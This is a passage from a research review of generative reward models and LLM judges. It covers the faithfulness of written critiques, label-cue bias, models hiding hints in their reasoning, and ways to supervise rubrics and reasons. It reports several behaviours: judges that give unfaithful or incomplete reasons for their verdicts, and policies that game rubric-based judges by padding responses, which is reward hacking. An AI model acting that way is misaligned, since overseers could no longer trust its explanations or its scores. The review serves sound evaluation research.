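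*RM-R1* reports that, in preparing critiques for its judge to imitate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet paid consistent attention to safety, whereas o3 was better on difficult tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. The paper gives no figures for this impression. If it is right, a model can be among the best at matching human reasons, as o3 was in Wang and colleagues' test, and still give too little weight to harm.

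## Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A judge could give every reason a human critic gives and still have picked the winning response because it was longer. Rationale consistency can't rule this out, because it compares the judge's written reasons with the human's and doesn't measure how the judge reached its verdict.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

A reason is plausible if readers find it convincing, correct if it is true of the response, and faithful if it helped to produce the verdict. Suppose a hiker asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. Response A, labelled "written by an expert", gives about 90°C, and Response B gives 100°C. The judge picks A and writes that B's figure is the one for sea level, which is both convincing and true. When only the label is moved to B, the judge picks B for its clear, direct wording. B contained the same error both times,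 so the label determined the verdict, but the judge doesn't mention it in either critique.

A critique can faithfully report the reason for a verdict even when that reason is false. For example, a judge might miscount the words in a response, reject it for being too long, and give that as its reason.

Readers' approval is weak evidence that a written reason is faithful. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when language models explain people's decisions, high plausibility ratings show that a model writes good rationales, not that it has found what drove the choice. People have a similar weakness, and Wang cites research in which they gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

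### Why writing first is not enough

The usual argument for trusting a critique rests on the order of the text. The judge writes the critique first and then generates the verdict from everything before it, including the critique, so the critique explains the verdict. For a prompt and responses x, a critique t and a verdict v,

P(t, v | x) = P(t | x) · P(v | x, t).

Many judges give their verdict before their reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges a common kind of instruction, which asks for the chosen response and then a brief reason. A reason written after the verdict can't have produced it, although it may describe what did.

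When the critique does come first, the last term of the formula still contains x as well as t, so the judge can look back at the responses and ignore what it has just written. Evidently it doesn't always do so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge whose verdict merely copied the conclusion it had already reached in its reasoning. But when the Qwen team at Alibaba (Wang and colleagues) tried rewarding a judge only for giving the reasons that human critics gave, the judge produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The team gives no figures for how often this happened, but the failure was serious enough that it made the final reward depend on both the reasons and the verdict. The judge then earned its score for reasons only if the verdict was right. This makes good reasons and right verdicts occur together but doesn't prove that the reasons produce the verdicts.

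A judge can also disregard the criterion in its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 health conversations while keeping each response the same, so a judge following the criterion should have reversed every verdict. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of the responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a Llama model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

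Even a verdict that depends entirely on the critique may have a cause the critique omits, because something in x can shape the critique. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. Two applications had identical finances and differed in one sentence about religious affiliation. The written reason for rejecting one was its debt-to-income ratio, and the written reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The effect is small, and the models tested did cite many other attributes that influenced them. But reading either loan decision alone would not have revealed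 the problem, since the ratio was real and a loan officer could reasonably have weighed it either way.

### Answers that settle early

A model may also have settled on an answer before it writes its reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the final multiple-choice answer from the hidden states partway through the reasoning. They also had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

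On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes could identify the answer early in the reasoning, well before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a smaller model and a weaker probe, and did not reproduce the early signal. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. The two results may be compatible, because Boppana and colleagues found that answers were readable earlier in larger models.

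An answer that can be read from a model's hidden states might still not affect what the model does next. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using models that were deciding whether to call a software tool. They could sometimes read the decision from the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the hidden states towards the other decision, the behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

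Reasoning can also affect the answer early on and then stop affecting it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models typically move between provisional answers and then commit to one, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. If judges behave the same way, part of a long critique may explain the verdict while the rest only elaborates on it.

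The direct evidence on judges is more limited. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that hidden states before the verdict predict whether four judges would change their verdicts if the responses swapped places. It did not show that the judges use this information.

### When only the labels change

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges from the outside, by changing something that should not matter. They call a judge cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations stay the same when the texts stay fixed and a cue with no bearing on quality changes. For verdicts, this means

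P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts).

For explanations, it means that measurable features of the text, such as how much it echoes a label, stay the same on average. A judge that fails has responded to something other than the evidence, but one that passes may still give unfaithful reasons, because its verdicts could depend on a feature of the texts that it doesn't mention.

The team built a collection of 1,000 summaries and used five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as judges. In the main test, one language model had written both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, with uninformative badges, with "true" labels, or with the "true" labels swapped. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and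 summary 2 to an older extraction program, but the label on summary 2 was false because a language model had written both.

Under the simplest instructions, the judge could declare a tie but never did. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 it preferred summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Uninformative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
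| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Every judge split its choices about evenly without labels, but most verdicts went one way when labels were added, so the labels clearly affected the verdicts. Swapping the labels did not swap the preference, so a simple preference for work labelled as a language model's doesn't explain the result. The paper's main text treats the swapped result as showing almost no label effect, while its appendix calls it strong anchoring. The presence of labels may have drawn the judges towards summary 1, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

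The two summaries in each pair were also close in quality, which is when an irrelevant cue is most likely to decide the outcome. When one summary came from a language model and the other actually came from an extraction program, the judges chose the language model's at least 97% of the time.

Tapwal and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with and without labels, using only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the two versions, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. The average was about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges. This is implausibly large if taken literally, since 0.75 on their formula means that the two explanations point in largely opposite directions. The share of explanations that echoed the label, which is easier to interpret, was about 43% for Mistral,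 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three. The labels affected the wording of some judges' reasons even when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers ran each test once and give no margins of error.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge gather its evidence before stating a preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with an exact passage. It cannot change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, and the totals determine the verdict. The closing justification may refer only to the notes.

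With this procedure, the five judges each declared ties on 824 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs without labels, and on 816 to 928 with labels of any kind. The few remaining choices split almost evenly. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted at most 2% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% under the simple instructions.

Asking for the four criteria without locking the notes did not have this effect. That version of the judge called at least 710 pairs ties when given no labels, but at most 215 when given "true" labels. It was meant to reason before deciding, but its printed output format puts the verdict before the explanation. The locked version differs from it in several ways, including the order, the quotations and the separate scoring step, so it isn't clear which difference helps.

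Most of the improvement comes from the judge calling ties. The human check found that ties were the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly cue-invariant and useless as a reward model. The comparison with extraction programs could have shown whether the locked judge still picks a clearly better summary, but the paper does not specify which instructions that comparison used. Locking also does not guarantee faithful notes, because a judge could still select passages that favour the summary it already prefers.

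### Whether models admit what moved them

An explanation might still be useful if the judge mentioned the irrelevant cue, because a reader could then discount the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often judges do this, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. Claude 3 Haiku chose a story 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. When the labels described authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 76% of its reasons for factual answers but only 13% for stories. In the story comparisons, those labels shifted its choices by 74 percentage points.

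Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, but the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points, which is within the noise for 100 pairs. All these judges gave their verdicts before their reasons, so the results may be worse than for judges that reason before deciding.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a user's suggested answer or information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A 2025 study had found rates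 of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. This suggests that a developer who keeps only a reasoning reward model's final critique could discard many of the acknowledgements. The exact gap is uncertain because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model can mention a hint in order to reject it, and a keyword count doesn't distinguish this from a real acknowledgement.

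Explanations also contain real information about how models decide. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked five language models to predict how another model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered, such as a diagnosis for a patient who differed in one or two details. They compared predictions made with and without the first answer's explanation:

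gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, it removes a fifth of the errors, so the gain is 0.2. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to draw on some knowledge that other models lack.

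But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

### Checking a critique without trusting it

Supporters of written judgements can reply that a critique can be useful without being faithful, because a reader can check it against the response. Checking is enough when the critique identifies a fault that by itself decides the response's quality. If a judge points out that a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours, the solution is wrong regardless of what led the judge to notice the error. The same is true of an advertisement that breaks a character limit or a summary that invents a quotation.

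Checking a critique's claims is less useful when the verdict depends on how much weight each fault gets. Suppose two job applications each contain a spelling mistake and leave out a required qualification, and the judge mentions these faults only in the one it rejects. Every sentence of the critique would pass a check, and the reader would notice the problem only by looking for faults in the winner too, which means judging the pair again. Some critiques can't be checked even partially, because they make claims such as that a poem is "more engaging", which a reader can't verify by pointing to a line in it.

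A correct reason can also be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing failed. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But the family also owned a suitable home, which disqualified it separately, so reducing its assets would not have made it eligible. In tests of 20 models on requests with several grounds for refusal, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, true reason did not include enough for the person to reverse the decision. Similarly, a student who corrects the one fault a judge names could still get the same verdict.

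One way to test whether a judge can explain its verdict is to ask it for a small edit that would reverse the verdict, then make the edit and run the judge again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applied this test to ordinary predictions rather than judges' verdicts. The share of edits that reversed the prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

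Faithfulness matters most when developers use the judge to train a policy, because the reward usually comes from the verdict and the policy doesn't receive the critique. If length decides close verdicts, the policy learns to write longer responses, even if every critique describes a real fault in the losing response. A developer who reads only the critiques would miss this problem. She would have to test the judge for length bias, as she would with a scalar reward model.

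## The case for judgements tied to rubrics or human critiques

When training rewards only the verdict, a judge's critiques tend to become vaguer because their content doesn't affect the reward. Developers can counter this by making the judge set out criteria before it compares the responses, rewarding it for finding the faults that people found, or checking parts of its assessment separately. Supporters of this approach accept most of the criticism of free-form judgements, but they argue that the problems come from leaving the reasons unsupervised, and that supervising them improves the verdicts as well as the critiques.

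### RM-R1: criteria before comparison

RM-R1 structures the judgement by instructing the judge to first classify the user's request as "reasoning" or "chat". "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers most other requests, including safety questions and changes of style.

For a reasoning request, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric for that request, gives each criterion a weight, and explains its choices. It then compares the responses on those criteria, quoting or summarising the passages it relies on. Either way, it ends with a verdict of A or B.

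RM-R1 trains its judge in two stages. In the first, distillation, the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 assessments by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models were shown which response people had preferred and wrote reasoning to justify it. In the second stage, the judge writes its own assessments and is trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning. RM-R1 uses both stages because imitation alone tends to overfit and reinforcement learning alone was unstable. Without distillation, a 14-billion-parameter model's reward fell sharply near the end of training.

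The developers tested each part of the method on RewardBench, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above, and the average also includes safety questions.

| Version | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5% | 81.5% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
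| With rubrics or own solutions | 93.0% | 82.5% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With sorting of requests | 92.3% | 82.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Full RM-R1, with distillation first | 95.3% | 83.1% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Rubrics, sorting and distillation each add only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so repeating the training might change their order. Distillation helps most clearly on ordinary chat, where it recovers most of the accuracy lost during reinforcement learning.

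Another comparison in *RM-R1* gives stronger support for written reasoning in general. The developers trained the same base model on the same data to give its verdict immediately. This model scored 90.9% on RewardBench, almost as high as RM-R1, but it scored 75.4% on RM-Bench, against 79.1% for RM-R1, and 65.9% on RMB, against 73.0%.

Because RM-R1's reinforcement learning still checks only the verdict, the instructions control the form of the critique but not its content. That may be why the 7-billion-parameter version so often gave flawed critiques even when its verdicts were correct. To supervise the content, developers need something to compare it with.

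### Rewarding the reasons that people gave

The human critiques in HelpSteer3 provide such a standard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus to the usual reward when the judge's critique makes the same main points as the human one:

- −1 if the output is in the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique does not match
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches

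The developer sets λ, the size of the bonus, between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and the judge makes four attempts at a pair. All four reach the right verdict, but only one earns the bonus by also making the human critic's points. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.5, with an average of 1.125, so training favours the sound critique and discourages the others. Without the bonus, all four would earn 1 and the judge would learn nothing from the pair.

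When the researchers paid the bonus regardless of the verdict, accuracy fell, and the match with human critiques stopped improving later in training.

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. The researchers tried paying the bonus where critiques existed and using the ordinary reward elsewhere, but this worked worse than having no bonus at all. They blame the inconsistency, since the same quality of critique could earn different rewards depending on the dataset. Their solution is a second model, MetaRM, which predicts the reward that a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. For a right verdict on a pair without one, the judge receives

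reward = 1 + max(0, m − 1),

where m is MetaRM's prediction. A wrong verdict still earns 0. MetaRM is a scalar model, so this design uses one scalar score to train a judge that writes. It learns from the pairs with human critiques and has to keep learning throughout, because the judge's writing changes. When the team left MetaRM fixed, its predictions became less accurate as training went on.

The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven of the team's tests. The paper gives averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

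The critiques also became more useful to a model revising an answer. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two responses and critiques of them, and told it to write a new response guided only by the critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, Gemini solved 87.2% with critiques from the new judge and 82.3%, or eight fewer problems, with critiques from the judge trained only on verdicts.

The Qwen team at Alibaba (Wang and colleagues) makes the reward depend more heavily on reasons by multiplying the two parts:

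reward = outcome × (1/n) · Σ Pₖ.

The outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of human reasons. The sum covers each position k where the judge's reason matches a human one, and Pₖ is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose the human critic gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The sum is 1 + 2/3, and a right verdict gets a reward of 0.42. If the second and third matched instead, the sum would be 1/2 + 2/3 and the reward 0.29. The judge therefore gets a higher reward when it puts the points that people care about at the top of its list. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets 0, the same as a wrong verdict, whereas the bonus method would give it 1.

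With the combined reward, the judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 examples rose from 25% to 37%, whereas it had fallen with outcome-only training. One-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, an unfamiliar area, consistency rose only from 24% to 25%, so the new reward mainly prevented a decline there.

Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy, changing nothing in the training except the reward.

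| Judge | Test | Outcome-only training | Reasons times outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The larger model's gain on JudgeBench is only 22 pairs. But JudgeBench tests objective correctness, and the judges had learned from human critiques in a different dataset, HelpSteer3. Copying its annotators' opinions would not obviously help with such questions, whereas a habit of checking evidence would. This result is therefore some of the best support for supervising judges' reasons.

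### EnGRICH, STEP-GRM and RightDiff

A single similarity score tells a judge how good its critique was but not what it left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept that detail. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only preference labels. From the human critiques, they trained one model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and another to mark each point in the judge's critique as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

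q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With three matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 0.67. If both faulty points were missing, it would be 0.75, so a false claim costs more than an omission. A right verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of q.

When every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, all the attempts would earn 0 and teach the judge nothing. EnGRICH therefore shows the judge one failed attempt with its marks, but not the correct verdict, and lets it try again. If the second attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one in training.

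The model that lists key points also keeps learning, including on pairs without human critiques, where it is trained to write lists that lead to higher scores for critiques with correct verdicts. The method needed this continued training to beat outcome-only training. When Li and colleagues froze the list-writing model, the 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.7% on seven tests, compared with 67.4% with outcome-only training and 70.3% with the full method.

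STEP-GRM, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, supervises a judge's verdict on each criterion as well as its choice of criteria. A judge that has already picked response A can write a sensible rubric and then rate A better on every criterion. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small model that is given the two responses and one criterion, but not the judge's final verdict, and answers A, B or tie. The judge earns a reward for the share of its criteria on which its verdict matches the small model's.

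The team uses reference rubrics during training to improve the criteria themselves. The judge first writes an assessment without access to the reference rubric. The same model then recalculates the probability of each word in the assessment given the rubric, and training favours the words that become more likely.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a preference often depends on a few differences between two particular responses, which a general rubric may not mention. The judge first lists the differences and labels each one material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while extra length is immaterial unless the user asked for it. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, applies it and gives a verdict.

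RightDiff's reward multiplies the verdict by the share of reference evidence that the judge found. It counts only as many of the judge's claims as there are items in the reference list, to stop the judge from guessing widely. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

The table compares training with and without supervision of the reasons. All measures of the reasons use HelpSteer3 examples. EnGRICH's figure for flawed critiques when training without this supervision comes from a version that kept the second attempts.

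| Judge | Measure | Reasons unsupervised | Reasons supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnGRICH | Right verdicts with flawed critiques | 25.8% | 17.1% |
| EnGRICH | Average accuracy, seven tests | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| STEP-GRM | Correct verdicts on single criteria | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| STEP-GRM | Average accuracy, RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| RightDiff | Right verdicts without matching evidence | 22.5% | 4.6% |
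| RightDiff | Average accuracy, RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.6% | 81.1% |

The judges' reasons improved more than their accuracy, but gains in reasons are also easier to get, because each team trained its judge to match a certain kind of reference and then measured how well it matched similar references. The accuracy gains, of about 1 to 3 points, are a more independent test.

The source of the references matters too. EnGRICH's references come from human critiques. For training, STEP-GRM and RightDiff use assessments by a large Qwen model, and the teams kept an assessment only if its verdict agreed with the human label. This filter checks only the verdict, so it can let weak reasons through, as it does in outcome-only training. The assessments may still be good, because the model that wrote them is much larger than the judges that learned from them.

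Li and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on their own base models and found little or no improvement over outcome-only training. The bonus method averaged 66.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 65.9% for outcome-only training, and 67.2% against 67.4% with a 12-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team's method did no better than outcome-only training with either model, but it was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and so trained on 12,000 pairs, while the others used all 60,000. A smaller training set can't explain the bonus method's result, but weaker tuning might, since researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

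### When models write their own rubrics

A rubric helps only if it contains the right criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose them. It uses 1,147 difficult pairs of responses selected from existing datasets, covering chat, code, science, instruction following and safety. In many, the worse response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Others involve requests with several requirements, or answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

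For each request, two annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their work into 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. The questions could cover needs the user had not stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Zhang and colleagues gave each judge the same response pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human-written one.

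| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges in the comparison did better when they wrote their own rubrics, but human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The gap between self-written and human rubrics was largest on safety. In one setup, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones, although there were only about 80 such pairs. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to write rubrics, scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing and below the 47% to 50% of three scalar models.

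In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric checks whether the response identifies the missing information and requests it. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right, so it favours a response that invents a 3% rate over one that asks for it.

More computation did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human criteria for each request and 85.3% with up to eight.

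The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, since the team chose pairs that mislead judges. The human rubrics may reflect the annotators' tastes as well as quality, which would help a judge predict human labels. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points across such different models.

Supporters of rubrics can reply that these results help their case. The same model goes from 57% to more than 80% when someone tells it what to look for, so its weakness is mostly in choosing criteria, and human critiques are a way to teach it to choose them. EnGRICH trains a model to do this, but RubricBench was not among its seven tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap this training would close.

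Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that response B did not provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as compulsory, so that less important qualities can't outweigh them.

### Faults that no rubric mentions

Training a policy against a fixed rubric does not penalize faults that the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one rubric-based judge and evaluated them with three leading models from other families. The training judge sometimes gave responses credit for criteria they had not met. A stronger judge reduced that problem but could not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Judges preferred the trained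 policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not.

According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the rubric-based judge preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The policy raised its success on such criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% by writing longer responses with more claims, but it did worse on criteria about what a response should avoid.

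A policy can also exploit the judge that applies the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to see when a policy began to exploit them.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't train against a fixed rubric. Leaving criteria out makes a rubric harder to game, but faults that no criterion covers still go unpenalised. Revision can add a criterion for such a fault if a person or a model notices it.

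Judges that write criteria for each pair can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw, such as an invented quotation. But a judge that has read the responses may write criteria to suit the one it already prefers. RubricBench's annotators avoided this by writing their criteria from the request alone. The model that wrote the rubrics for RightDiff's training examples saw the request and the list of differences, but not the full responses. The trained judge has no such safeguard, because it reads both responses and writes everything in one go.

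### The cost of human critiques

People can choose between two responses faster than they can explain the choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for good human critiques limits how far their method can scale. But they argue that the extra work is small for a developer who already collects reasons, because annotators only need to organise them into a list. Asking for reasons also encourages annotators to label more carefully.

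MetaRM and EnGRICH reduce the cost by learning from a limited number of critiques and applying what they learn to pairs that have only labels. Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Accuracy and the quality of the judge's critiques rose with each increase, starting with the first 3,000.

STEP-GRM and RightDiff avoid the cost of human critiques by using a large model's assessments instead. Wang and colleagues advise caution about this because even the leading models they tested had low rationale consistency. Newer models may do better, but a developer who relies on their critiques would need to check a sample against human critiques.

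Supervising reasons also makes training slower. The bonus method increased the time for each training step from 156 to 196 seconds, or 26%, with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and by 17% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Those figures assume that the developer grades some critiques while the judge is still writing others. If grading waits until the judge has written them all, the smaller judge's steps take 85% longer. The trained judge doesn't need the human critiques or the models that graded its reasons, so they add no time or computation to each judgement.

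## Accuracy and results in training, compared

A good reward model agrees with people and produces a better policy when its verdicts serve as rewards. Generative judges lead many published rankings of agreement with people. Their lead is often smaller when researchers build scalar and generative reward models from the same base model and preference data, and most of it can disappear in policy training unless developers convert the verdicts into rewards carefully.

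### Why leaderboards mislead

Models on a leaderboard differ in size, training data and age as well as design. In 2026, Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team reported an average of 84.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench for their 30-billion-parameter judge, and 67.8% for the better of two scalar models from 2024. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family averages 78.0% on the same tests, based on the scores Wu and colleagues list. Using this newer scalar model in the comparison narrows the gap from 16.8 points to 6.6.

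Teams also calculate overall scores differently. Wu and colleagues list GPT-4o twice on JudgeBench, with the same scores in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding but overall scores of 56.6% and 59.8%. The lower figure is the average over all pairs, and the higher one is the average of the four subject scores.

Accuracy figures also differ in how they treat the order of the responses. Wu and colleagues' counts for their own judge add up to 700 verdicts on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so they evidently score each order separately. Several older judges in the same table score between 13% and 40%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a stricter rule that requires the right verdict in both orders. A scalar model has the same accuracy under either rule because its scores don't depend on the order.

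Results on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, have not shown whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares a new generative judge with seven leading reward models on five tests, including RewardBench 2. Only one of the seven is scalar, a Skywork model from 2024 rather than the newer V2. It still had the highest score of any open model on one of the five tests.

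### Con-J: the same model and the same preferences

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison. They trained a scalar model and a generative judge, Con-J, from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the same human preferences. Their private commercial data had about 120,000 pairs for text creation, such as poems and headlines, and about 50,000 each for mathematics and code.

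To train Con-J, the team had the base model write eight judgements of each pair of answers and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label. Sometimes all eight verdicts agreed, so the team also told the model to favour the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. They then used DPO to make judgements with correct verdicts more likely relative to those with wrong ones.

| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
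|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Scalar model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Judge that only imitated right judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Con-J's lead over the scalar model was statistically significant only in text creation, where it was 3 points. The training method made a much larger difference. A judge trained only to imitate judgements with correct verdicts was at most 1.8 points better than the untrained model, and would have scored far below the scalar model in every domain. Either design can therefore win a comparison, depending on how well each was trained.

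Ye and colleagues also tested what each design learns from biased data. They used pairs of mathematics solutions in which the preferred one was correct and the other was wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite some of the pairs. In one experiment, it gave the correct solutions a more conversational format and the wrong ones a more formal format. In another, it lengthened the correct solutions without adding information. A model could then identify the preferred solution by its style. The team tested the models on pairs with the pattern reversed, so that choosing by style would lead to the wrong solution.

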